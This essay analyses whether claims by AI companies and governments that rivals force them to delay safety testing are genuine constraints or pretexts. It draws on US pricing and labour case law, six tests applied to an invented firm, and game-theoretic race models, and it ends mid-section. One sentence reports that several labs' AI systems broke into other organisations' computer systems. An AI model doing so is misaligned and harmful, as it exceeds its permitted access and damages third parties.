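# Competitive pressure as a reason for delaying AI safety measures: real constraint or pretext

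## What it means to say that rivals leave no choice

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, and the governments that might regulate them, often say they are putting off a safety measure because a competitor would pull ahead. This reason comes up in disputes about how long to test a model before release, whether to halt training after an accident, and whether to pass a law. On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave it on behalf of the whole country. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was speaking at a Breitbart News event in Washington. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* described his remarks as an apparent response to Americans who object to large data centres near their homes.

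A competitive claim is a statement that competition from a rival company or state rules out a safety measure, or allows it only later or in weaker form. Such a claim may be true, an honest mistake, or a convenient excuse. The difference matters because the remedies differ. A rule that also covers the rival should bring the safety measure about if competition is the real obstacle, but a company that was using competition as an excuse will find another excuse once the rule is in place.

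The companies at issue are the frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In the United States these are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The Chinese companies trailing them include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The safety measures at stake are of four kinds. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing it, and they can guard its weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They can also build safeguards that stop users from getting help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and they can pause training until they understand the models they already have. These measures have some urgency because, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google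 each disclosed between July and September 2026 that their own AI had broken into other organisations' systems.

Hardly anyone at the frontier proposes to do without safety measures. The major developers already test their models before release, as the blogger thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he doubts that the tests constrain the developers. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many weeks safety measures should take, how high the standard should be and who should check. Even if competition rules out one measure, it may not rule out another. For example, two months after saying that America could not pause, Bessent expected to exchange methods with China for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

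### Cost and constraint

Suppose a company has just finished a model that would earn $50 million a week. The company's lead, which is the time its nearest rival would need to match its present capability, is twelve weeks. Its safety staff ask for a six-week test before release. The safety delay, which is the time a safety measure adds to training or release, is therefore six weeks.

If the company runs the test, it forgoes $300 million, or at least gets the money later. The rival keeps working during the test but still needs another six weeks when the test ends. The company can therefore truthfully say that the test would cost it money, but not that it would fall behind.

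If the rival is three weeks away instead of twelve, it releases an equally good model in week three and has the market to itself until week six. "We would fall behind" is now true, although the test is the same and the company still forgoes at least the same $300 million. The only difference is that the company's lead is now three weeks shorter than the delay, whereas before it was six weeks longer. Checking a competitive claim therefore requires some estimate of both the lead and the delay.

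The calculation assumes that the rival neither speeds up nor stops for tests of its own, and that the company makes no progress on its next model while the finished one is being tested. The second assumption is often wrong, because researchers can keep working on the next model while a delayed release holds up sales, although a pause in training does delay their work.

The answer depends, too, on which rival the company has in mind. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment, that is, how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "substantial". According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he reasoned that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart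 and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Against a lead of six months, a six-week delay uses up a little under a quarter. Against an American competitor three weeks back, it uses up everything and more. (Amodei's figures are ceilings, so the lead at any given moment may be a good deal shorter.)

A company that falls behind a rival may still have a choice. A constraint is binding if removing it would change the decision, so a rival binds a company if the company would adopt the measure if it had no rival or if the rival had to follow the same rule. The limit must be real, and the decision must depend on it. The company with twelve weeks to spare faces no real limit. If a company would refuse to give up $300 million for the test even without a rival, its decision depends on its unwillingness to pay, not on the rival.

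In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, list what the first company to market may gain: patents and secrets, customers who find switching inconvenient, and early access to scarce hardware and talent. A later company may also benefit, because it can free-ride on the leader's research, knows more about the market, and faces clearer rules. They concede that there may be no first-mover advantage in AI, in which case speed is worth less and companies have less reason to race at the expense of safety. A company that says it would fall three weeks behind therefore still needs to explain how those three weeks would harm it.

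The companies' best reply is that revenue pays for the chips on which a developer trains its next model, so a large enough loss of sales this year can become a loss of position next year. That is a fair argument, but it needs estimates of how much revenue a company would lose, how much computing power that revenue would have bought, and how many weeks the company would fall behind as a result. Some losses evidently do not have this effect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. This is the company's own account of itself, and thezvi thinks it only sometimes lives up to it. But if the account is right, Anthropic went on to lead the field despite these sacrifices, so competitive pressure had not made them impossible.

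### Whether the rival binds, and whether it was the reason

Whether rivals left the company no choice is a separate question from whether they were the reason its decision-makers acted as they did. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real reason for a decision, whether or not the stated fact is true. A true claim about rivals can therefore be a pretext, and a false one can be sincere, though people tend to confuse the two questions and assume that true claims must be honest and false ones must be lies.

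In the simplest case, a company says its rival leaves it no choice, and this is both true and the company's actual reason. For example, a company three weeks ahead of its rival wants to run a six-week safety test but drops it because the rival would take its largest customers. When a regulator proposes the same test for both, the company agrees at once. Anyone who wants the test run should work on getting the rule adopted instead of criticizing the company.

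Next, suppose the executives believe they are three weeks ahead of the rival, but the rival's latest training run has failed and it is really twenty weeks behind. They drop the test for the reason they give. This is a mistaken constraint, a competitive claim that is sincere but false. The mistake is easy to make because developers guard their progress closely.

A developer can also be mistaken about a rival's character. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley described a developer that sees about an 80% chance of things going right if it builds the technology quickly itself, and only about 60% if anyone else in the race does. Given those estimates, stopping alone is a bad bet even for a company with no interest in profit. But two rivals can each sincerely believe that they are the more careful one, and at least one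 of them must be wrong.

A true constraint can also be cover for another motive. Suppose a company really is three weeks ahead, and its chief executive announces that it must skip the test because otherwise a reckless competitor would decide where the technology goes. The managers who made the decision never discussed this. Their bonuses depend on having the top-ranked model at the end of the year. Without a rival, first place would have been safe and they would have run the test, so the rival does constrain the company. The stated reason is still a pretext, because nobody skipped the test out of fear of a reckless competitor. If the competitor turned out to be scrupulous, the stated reason would disappear, but the company would still skip the test.

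In the remaining kind of claim, the rival neither constrains the company nor is its reason for delaying the safety measure. For example, a company knows that it is twelve weeks ahead but says that competitors are close behind, because it does not want outside testers to find a flaw in its model. Most people mean this kind of claim when they call competitive pressure an excuse. In a subtler version, every stated fact is correct. The lead really is three weeks, but the company never budgeted for the test and would have skipped it even without a rival. Outsiders can check the lead more easily than any other part of a competitive claim, and here they would find it accurate and be misled about why the company skipped the test.

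Companies can also be suspected of using safety as a pretext. Under StanislavKrym's post, another commenter asked whether Anthropic's delay was "safety-washing", suggesting that the company might have just finished one round of initial training and would have moved its computers to later stages of training anyway. The commenter was guessing and gave no evidence, but the question is a good one, and companies that cite safety should have to answer it just as companies that cite competition do.

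### Mixed motives

A company's decision can go through because several groups, such as safety staff, salespeople, investors and the board, want it for different reasons. The examples above leave this out by treating a company as a single decision-maker. Even people with the same job disagree. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

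Askell and colleagues assume for the sake of analysis that companies care only about profit. They say they do not believe this, since people who care about the effects of their work run, invest in and staff these companies. They also warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help to make them so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, takes a sceptical view of Amodei's September call for a slower industry. He observes that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, which he considers worth knowing even if the concern is genuine. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a wide range of reactions to the call, with some readers at one end taking it for a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale.

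Governments, too, can have more than one reason for opposing heavy rules. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports Bessent's warnings about Beijing alongside a second argument he made to Congress, that the large AI companies must not capture their regulators "because that will stop innovation". This second argument does not depend on China, but it also weighs against heavy rules, and he may well believe both.

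A second motive does not by itself make a competitive claim a pretext. It is more useful to consider whether the decision would change if each reason were removed in turn. Suppose a company skips the six-week test because of a rival and also because of the date of its stock market listing. If either reason would have been enough, removing the rival changes nothing. The rival then does not bind, and a rule for the whole industry would not by itself get the test done, even though the worry about the rival was real. If the company needed both reasons to override the safety staff's objections, removing either one changes the decision, so both bind. A competitive claim is a pretext when the reason it gives played no part in the decision. When that reason was one of several that did, the claim is incomplete, which is a lesser and much more common fault.

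### How every company's claim can be true at once

If every frontier developer says that its rivals prevent it from slowing down, they may all be telling the truth. Suppose two companies are three weeks apart and each is considering the six-week test. Testing alone would leave the leader three weeks behind and the follower nine weeks behind. If both test, the gap stays at three weeks. It also stays at three weeks if neither tests, but then both models are untested. Both companies might much prefer that both test. Yet whatever the other does, each improves its own position by skipping the test, and each can truthfully say that the other is the reason.

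A company that says its rivals leave it no choice is describing a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues define this as a situation in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes that it is in its own interest not to. In their account, one company spends less on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then have a reason to cut safety as well. This becomes a race to the bottom, in which each competitor cuts safety because the others may, until all are less safe than any of them wanted and, at the extreme, winning is barely worth it even to the winner.

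Amodei (2026) builds the proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier* around this problem. By pacing he means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, but he argues that limiting the rate of progress requires the industry to act together and governments to help. Coordination, he says, would give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage. One would expect this position from someone constrained by rivals, but it is also an easy one to take, because a developer that agrees to slow down only if everybody else does gives up nothing until they do. The same is true of the support that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon expressed.

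Not every industry with impatient competitors ends up in a race to the bottom on safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues suggest that they avoid such a race because regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive to sell. The lowest level of safety at which they can profitably compete is therefore higher. Competition that traps companies can also be good for everyone else. In a price war, each seller would prefer that all of them kept prices up, and buyers benefit because they can't. A race on safety is different because the harm falls partly on people who never bought the product.

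Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, argues in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that the companies stalled meaningful regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said. Even if he is right, the companies' claims about competitive pressure today could still be true, since they can be constrained by a situation they helped create. But they would have a weaker excuse, and there would be more reason to question their claim that they would gladly accept a law or agreement that binds them and their rivals alike.

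## Six tests of a claim that a rival forces the decision

American courts and agencies have judged claims about competitive pressure since the 1930s, mostly in disputes over prices and wages. In one line of cases, a seller who charges some customers less than others says it had to match a rival. In another, an employer refuses a raise and says it cannot afford one. Neither body of law covers an AI company that cuts a safety test and blames its competitors, but the judges had to decide how much proof to require for such claims and who may see it. Most of the six tests below are based on their answers.

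### A seller who blames a rival's price

The Robinson-Patman Act of 1936 forbids a seller to charge customers different prices for the same goods where the difference may harm competition. Section 2(b) of the Clayton Act, as amended by the 1936 Act, allows the seller to defend itself by showing that it charged the lower price in good faith to match what a competitor was already offering. In *Standard Oil Co. v. FTC* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court made this meeting-competition defence a complete one, which protects the seller even if the price difference does injure competition.

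In *Federal Trade Commission v. Staley Mfg Co* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court found that the corn-syrup maker A. E. Staley had not proved that it set its prices in response to competitors' prices. Staley made its syrup in Decatur, Illinois, but charged every customer the Chicago price plus freight from Chicago. Even buyers in Decatur paid 18 cents per hundred pounds for this nonexistent freight. Staley answered that its competitors already priced this way when it entered the business in 1920, and that it had followed them. The justices did not accept that following an industry practice was the same as responding to a competitor's price. Staley had also let favoured buyers keep purchasing at old prices long after an increase. Its only justification was reports from salesmen, brokers and buyers, which it had made no effort to check.

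A seller must instead show facts that would lead "a reasonable and prudent person" to believe that the lower price would match a rival's. The U.S. Supreme Court returned to this standard in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), after the government had prosecuted makers of gypsum board for fixing prices. The manufacturers had been telling one another what they charged, and said the defence required them to check customers' reports of cheaper offers in this way.

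The Court held that it did not. A good-faith belief is enough, and a seller can support one with similar reports from other customers, a customer's threat to leave, documents, market data or its past dealings with the customer. Asking the rival would add little, because a company secretly offering a discount has as much reason to lie about it as the customer does. If the rivals agree to tell one another the truth, no discount stays secret for long and nobody gains by offering one. Such exchanges can easily lead to price-fixing, so the Court kept them under close antitrust scrutiny. Two AI developers who compared release dates to decide how long to test would face similar problems. Each might gain by misleading the other, and an understanding about timing could raise antitrust questions, although the gypsum case concerned only prices.

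Because belief is enough, an honest seller can keep the defence even if it is wrong. The Court cited an earlier case in which a seller did so although its price turned out to be lower than the rival's. In the terms of the previous section, the law excuses a mistaken constraint if the mistake was reasonable.

Competitive pressure does not excuse a decision when it is only a pretext. In *Falls City Industries v. Vanco Beverage* (1983, reproduced by FindLaw), a Louisville brewer charged its Indiana wholesalers 10 to 30 per cent more than its Kentucky ones. Drinkers from Evansville, Indiana, crossed the state line for cheaper beer, and the Evansville wholesaler sued. The brewer said that competition in Kentucky kept its price there low. The lower courts rejected this defence, partly because the brewer had created the gap by raising its Indiana price to increase its profits.

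The justices saw nothing wrong with the profit motive, reasoning that a prudent business may earn what it can in one market while matching its rivals in another. But they required the brewer to prove that it had good grounds to believe its Kentucky competitors were charging as little as it was, and that its own low price was actually a response to theirs. A seller may know that a rival's price is low and still have some other reason for charging less. The response must also fit the competition as the seller knows it and last no longer than that competition does. The justices sent the case back because the lower courts had never decided whether the brewer met these conditions.

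### An employer who says it cannot pay

In the summer of 1953, the ironworkers' union at Truitt Manufacturing, a steel company in Greensboro, North Carolina, asked for a raise of ten cents an hour. The company offered two and a half cents. As Dau-Schmidt tells the story in *The Duty to Bargain in Good Faith*, the company's lawyer, Dick Douglas, had warned its managers not to plead poverty, because the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces collective bargaining law, had recently begun to demand proof from employers who did. The company's president, W. B. Truitt, lost his temper anyway and told the union's negotiators, "If we give you that raise, we will go broke!" The negotiators looked at each other and smiled.

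The union then asked to have an accountant examine the books. The company refused, saying that its finances had nothing to do with the bargaining. The Board found that the company had failed to bargain in good faith, and six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co* (1956). The majority held that a claim important enough to raise in bargaining is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". The Board asked only for reasonable proof, in a form that would not delay the talks, and the majority did not hold that every employer who claims it cannot pay must prove it. Justice Felix Frankfurter and two colleagues thought that the Board had given too much weight to a single refusal and wanted it to consider the company's conduct as a whole.

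The union never saw the books, because the two sides had already settled on a raise of two and a half cents immediately and another two and a half cents a year later. In 2004 Truitt's son John told Dau-Schmidt that the company had not been at risk of bankruptcy, but that his father's statements had been largely correct. If he remembered correctly, the company fought the case up to the Supreme Court to avoid proving a claim that was mostly true.

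Douglas had also argued that the company never claimed to be unable to pay, only that a larger raise would make it uncompetitive when it bid for jobs. The examiner who heard the case dismissed the difference as semantics, but the Board later adopted a similar distinction. In *Nielsen Lithographing* (1991), it held that an employer who says only that a raise would put it at a competitive disadvantage has not claimed that it cannot pay, and so does not have to open its books.

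The distinction makes some sense, since a company at a disadvantage may still be able to afford the raise. The previous section separated cost from constraint for the same reason. But companies can also benefit from the distinction by wording their claims carefully. Douglas had learned this long before 1991, and in later negotiations he made sure that his clients never claimed to be unable to pay. An AI company that says a longer test would put it behind its rivals is also claiming a disadvantage, so by analogy it would not have to prove its claim to anyone. That rule may work in wage talks, where the union can strike if it does not believe the employer. The public has no comparable way to respond to a developer, so the tests that follow apply however the developer words its claim.

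### Evidence

A claim passes the evidence test if the claimant names the rival and the facts it had when it decided support what it says about that rival. "Our competitors are close behind" fails unless the claimant says which competitors and how close. Governments should meet the same standard. A minister who cites a foreign state ought to know which laboratories there are close and what that estimate is based on.

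A claim that passes these tests was reasonable when the claimant made it, and evidence that emerged later should not count against the claimant. The claim may still be false, and it may not have influenced the decision.

The source of the facts matters as much as their number. Staley's salesmen could sell more syrup at a lower price, so they had a motive to believe that competitors were undercutting them. A developer's sales staff are in a similar position when a customer tells them that a rival will soon release something better. Independent reports that agree, or a rival's own published results, deserve more weight.

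A company can most easily game this test after it has made its decision. Executives who have already decided to skip a safety evaluation can ask their staff for a memo on the competition, and the memo may be accurate, so it is worth checking whether it was written before the decision. A sincere company can also fail the test in public if its best information came from a source it promised not to name.

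### Size

A claim passes the size test if the safety measure would delay the company by longer than its lead over the rival. The company would then fall behind, but the test does not show how much that would hurt it or whether anyone considered this when making the decision. If the claim fails, the measure would cost the company money but would not put it behind the rival.

Both numbers are estimates, and the company has some control over one of them. A test that takes six weeks with five testers might take four weeks with ten. A company that wants to avoid the test can keep the team small and then complain about the delay. An outsider should therefore ask how long the measure would take if the company seriously tried to do it quickly.

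The result can also change when measures are considered together. Suppose a company has an eight-week lead and its critics want four measures that take three weeks each, one after another. Each measure fits within the lead, but all four would take twelve weeks. The company can truthfully say that it cannot adopt all four without losing its lead. But if it adopts none, competition explains only part of the refusal, because it had time for two.

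The comparison does not work for a company that is already behind. Its lead is zero, so any delay exceeds it and every claim passes the test. Such a company needs to explain what it would lose by waiting a few more weeks, such as customers who are about to sign long contracts with the leader.

### Removal

The removal test applies when competitive pressure eases, for example because a rival's training run fails or a regulator holds up its release, and the claimant has a few months to spare. The test is whether the claimant then does what it said competition had prevented. This is the closest an outsider can come to observing whether a constraint was binding. The rule in the beer case rests on similar reasoning, since the brewer could keep its low price in Kentucky only while competitors there gave it reason to.

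If a company restores the full safety test after its rival suffers a setback, that is good evidence that pressure from the rival had prevented full testing. If the company still doesn't restore the test, the reason was probably something else.

A company can fail this test for innocent reasons. It may not know that its rival is in trouble, or another rival may have taken that one's place. It may also have let its testers go under competitive pressure and need months to replace them, so the original claim could have been true even though testing hasn't recovered. Passing can also be misleading. If a company lengthens its safety testing just after both a rival's setback and a scandal of its own, the scandal may be the better explanation.

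Outsiders can sometimes check the claim without waiting for a rival to fail, by comparing a company's own products. Many companies have some products that face close competition and others that face almost none. If a developer spends equally little time testing both kinds, competition is unlikely to be the reason.

### Common rule

A company whose rivals really prevent it from testing for longer should welcome a rule that makes everyone test for longer. The common-rule test is whether the company supports such a rule when one is on offer. For a government, the equivalent test is whether it supports an agreement that binds the foreign state it complains about. A later section covers how AI companies have behaved when legislators offered them such rules.

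A company can support a safety law out of self-interest. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay for an audit that costs $20 million a year. That is less than 1 per cent of sales for a company with annual revenue of $2.6 billion, but 40 per cent for one with revenue of $50 million. The larger company may back the law because it will drive the smaller one out, whether or not it improves safety. A company also risks little by supporting a law that has no chance of passing.

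Opposition can be honest. The rule may demand a test that experts consider useless, or bind only domestic companies when the rival is foreign. A company that objects on such grounds should be able to say what change would satisfy it. If legislators make that change, the company's response is better evidence of its motives than its first answer. A company that finds a new objection each time the old one is resolved probably does not want the rule in any form.

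### Consistency

People who believe in a threat usually act on it even when that is inconvenient. The consistency test is whether the claimant does so, or mentions the rival only when the rival is a reason to save money. A developer that says it must hurry because a reckless competitor is close behind should be guarding its model's weights closely, since a competitor that stole them would catch up overnight. A government that says it cannot regulate because a foreign state is about to overtake it should be willing to restrict sales of advanced chips to that state, even though its own manufacturers would lose customers.

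Another test is whether the claimant tells other audiences the same thing. A chief executive might tell legislators that competitors are weeks from catching up and, in the same month, tell investors that the company's lead is secure. The two statements are unlikely to both be true, and the risk of a lawsuit for misleading investors is a reason to give more weight to what they were told.

A claimant that passes the tests probably believes what it says. It can still be wrong about the rival, and a sacrifice it makes may have a second purpose, as security does when it also keeps out ordinary thieves. Failure is weaker evidence of insincerity in a large organisation, where the people who talk to legislators may never have met those who set the security budget. The cause may only be poor coordination.

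### Disclosure

The last test is whether the claimant will show its evidence to an outsider. Publication is often too much to ask, because a company that publishes its estimate of a rival's progress may also reveal its own. The union at Truitt first proposed a more limited disclosure, in which a certified accountant would look at the books. A developer could similarly let an independent reviewer read its estimates in confidence, and only a company that refuses even this clearly fails the test. A reviewer who saw several developers' estimates could also compare them without the developers having to talk to each other.

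The steel company's case shows that a refusal to open the files does not prove a claim false. The company's claim seems to have been largely true, and it refused on principle. The appeals court that first ruled in its favour worried that unions would demand information to pressure employers into granting unjustified raises rather than revealing their finances. Critics of an AI company can apply similar pressure by asking for documents that they know it cannot safely release. A company that does open its files may choose which ones to show. A reviewer who sees the memo about the rival but not the minutes of the meeting learns what the managers knew but not why they acted.

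### The tests applied to an invented company

Frankfurter complained that the Board had decided a case on one fact, and the same complaint applies to judging a claim by one test. The six results have to be read together, and they will often disagree.

Suppose that on 6 March a company called Calder finishes a model that will earn it $30 million a week. Its safety staff ask for eight weeks to test whether the model can break into computer networks. The managers allow two weeks and tell reporters they have no choice, because a competitor called Pell is about to catch up.

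Calder has named Pell as its rival, and it has a memo from 2 March that puts Pell four to seven weeks behind. The memo draws on Pell's published results and on separate reports from two customers who had tried an early version of Pell's model, which is enough to pass the evidence test. The result on size differs between the two safety tests that Calder refused. The full test would have taken eight weeks, longer than the highest estimate of the lead, so it would have let Pell overtake. The shorter test would have taken three weeks, less than the lowest estimate, so competition from Pell doesn't explain why Calder refused it.

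In April Pell's training run fails. By June Calder has a new version ready, and its own analysts think Pell needs sixteen weeks to match it. The safety staff again ask for eight weeks, and the managers again allow two and tell reporters that Pell is about to catch up. Calder fails the removal test. It explains that several testers left in the spring. That might have been a good excuse, but an outside firm had offered to do the missing work for $3 million.

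Meanwhile, a legislature is considering a bill that would require eight weeks of testing from every developer, including Pell. Calder opposes the first draft because the eight weeks would begin only after an agency had processed the paperwork. When the sponsor removes that clause, Calder supports the bill. Calder passes the common-rule test because its objection was fair and it kept its word. It passes only narrowly, because each round of testing costs about $4 million, which Calder earns in a day but some of its smaller competitors do not earn in a year.

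Calder does worse on consistency. It rents spare chips to Pell for $1 million a week, and it renewed the contract on 16 March, ten days after it cut the safety test and gave Pell as the reason. Pell might have found chips elsewhere, but a company that thought a few weeks were decisive would at least have made Pell look for another supplier.

Calder behaves well on disclosure. It lets an auditor appointed by the legislature read the March memo and the minutes of the meeting at which the managers cut the test. The auditor confirms the memo's date and finds that the managers did discuss Pell at length. They also discussed the $180 million in sales that six more weeks of testing would delay or lose.

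The June claim was a pretext, since the managers knew that Pell was sixteen weeks behind when they said otherwise. The March claim was incomplete but not a pretext, because they had good reason to think that Pell was close and were worried about it, but left out the money. It is harder to say whether Pell was a binding constraint in March. In June the lost sales were apparently enough to produce the same decision without any threat from Pell, so they would probably have been enough in March too. If Calder had run the full test in June, the same memo and minutes would have suggested that its rival really had constrained it. Because it did not, the legislature should expect Calder to look for ways to shorten the test even under a law that binds Pell, and will need someone to check that all eight weeks take place.

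## What models of competition predict about safety

The size test assumes the rival keeps the same pace whatever the company does. A real rival has to decide how many of its own precautions to give up to overtake, and it may conclude that overtaking is too dangerous. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions like this, where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The solution to most of the models below is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

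### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

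Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team does not care who wins, to 1, when it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In this model, the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down. A team with no competitors would always choose complete safety, so if the leader chooses anything less, it must be because of its rivals. The model therefore can't represent a team that uses competition as a pretext, but it does show when competition is a real constraint.

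Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ, and because it values success at 1, overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), since the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets 1 − e when that happens. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

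s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e),

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Its safety level is min(1, Δ/e).

With a lead of Δ = 0.3 and enmity of e = 0.6, the leader chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to overtake. Winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it stays behind. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Overtaking would then be worth almost 0.5, against 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for staying behind, so the leader is right that it would lose the race with a safety level of 0.8.

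With a lead of Δ = 0.7, Δ/e is about 1.17, so the leader chooses complete safety. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety below 0.3, but it does better by accepting the payoff of 0.4 it gets from the leader's certain success. Once Δ reaches e, which is 0.6 here, the leader behaves exactly as it would if it had no rival.

This last case shows a weakness in the size test. Complete safety lowers the leader's score by one unit, which is more than its lead of 0.7, so a claim that the leader cannot be completely safe without losing its lead would pass the test. But the claim is false, because the follower would not take a risk of more than 70 per cent just to come first. The size test is right when e = 1, and also when the follower does not believe in the danger, since such a follower overtakes whenever it can.

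Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing, affects the calculation. A company that says a reckless competitor leaves it no choice is therefore making a claim about that competitor's preferences.

### How many teams race and what they know

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, evenly between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions. When μ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take almost no precautions. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster:

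| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes a disaster more likely in each of these cases, but not in a race where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Strong teams in such a race take no risks because they expect to win anyway, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

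A race is always safest when no team knows anything about any team's capabilities, including its own. Knowing that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gives a team a reason to gamble. This is an argument for letting companies show their estimates to a reviewer in confidence, as the disclosure test allows, instead of publishing them.

However, each team in this model chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. When companies can watch each other and change course, information can have the opposite effect.

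### When two companies would slow down without a law

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, start from Amodei's call for pacing and ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed, and sees how far the other has got. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger until the more capable model gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

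In one of their illustrations, a company's progress at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety research advances at half that speed. If both companies race, each one's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1. If both slow to the speed of safety research, the rate falls to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If only one slows, its profits stop growing, because its own progress adds 1 and its rival's takes away 1. Slowing alone therefore lowers a company's rate by 1, twice as much as when both slow.

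The companies weigh these losses against the danger of racing. Fudenberg and Koh measure this danger by the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the actual, changing risk does.

If the effective hazard is below 0.5, each company earns more when both race than when both slow down. A profit-maximizing company would therefore not want a rule that slowed both, and one that says it would slow down if its rival did is either mistaken or insincere. If the hazard is above 1, the leading company gains by slowing down for at least a while even if its rival keeps racing, so it cannot truthfully say that its rival leaves it no choice.

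When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both companies would prefer to pace, but if each expects the other to race, each does best by racing too. The competitive claim is then true, though it would be false in an identical industry where companies expected each other to show restraint. In the illustration, the effective hazard is 0.9, and a company with a slight lead over a rival determined to race earns about 1.5 per cent less by slowing down than by racing.

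Pacing also requires the leader to give up its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the company in front waits for the other to catch up before both advance at the speed of safety research. They show that the threat of a race can also sustain pacing, with both companies racing forever once either one stops pacing.

Such a threat works only if a company finds out in time that its rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model internally and releasing it. A longer delay lets a company build a bigger lead in secret, and at intermediate levels of risk, pacing breaks down once the delay is too long. They suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance through outside evaluators like those Anthropic has promised to admit.

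In the model, safety research advances at the same rate whatever the companies do, which is a major simplification. If that research depends on experiments with the newest AI models, a pause would slow it and be worth less. On the other hand, the companies in the model ignore any harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies took some of that harm into account.

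Askell and colleagues discuss the same considerations without the mathematics in a 2019 paper. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust each other to do so, gain more when everybody cooperates, and lose more when nobody does. This is also more likely if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating on those who cooperate. A company can truthfully blame its rivals for its delays when trust is low and it would lose a lot by cooperating alone. Evaluators improve trust by reporting on companies' internal progress, and legal penalties make cheating less profitable.

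### Racing to release, or waiting for someone else to go first

After developing a model, a company must also decide when to release it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two companies that can either release a product immediately or spend one period testing it. If the product is unsafe, releasing it causes a catastrophe, and the company bears only part of the loss. The company can then withdraw the product to prevent further harm. The company that releases first keeps more than half of the market later.

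Suppose a company with the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe product and pays 5 in liability for an unsafe one. Two companies have products so alike that either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 20 per cent. A perfect test takes one period. If both companies test, they share the market in the second period and each can expect 0.4. If both release immediately, each can expect 0.3, because they earn money for longer but may have to pay for a catastrophe.

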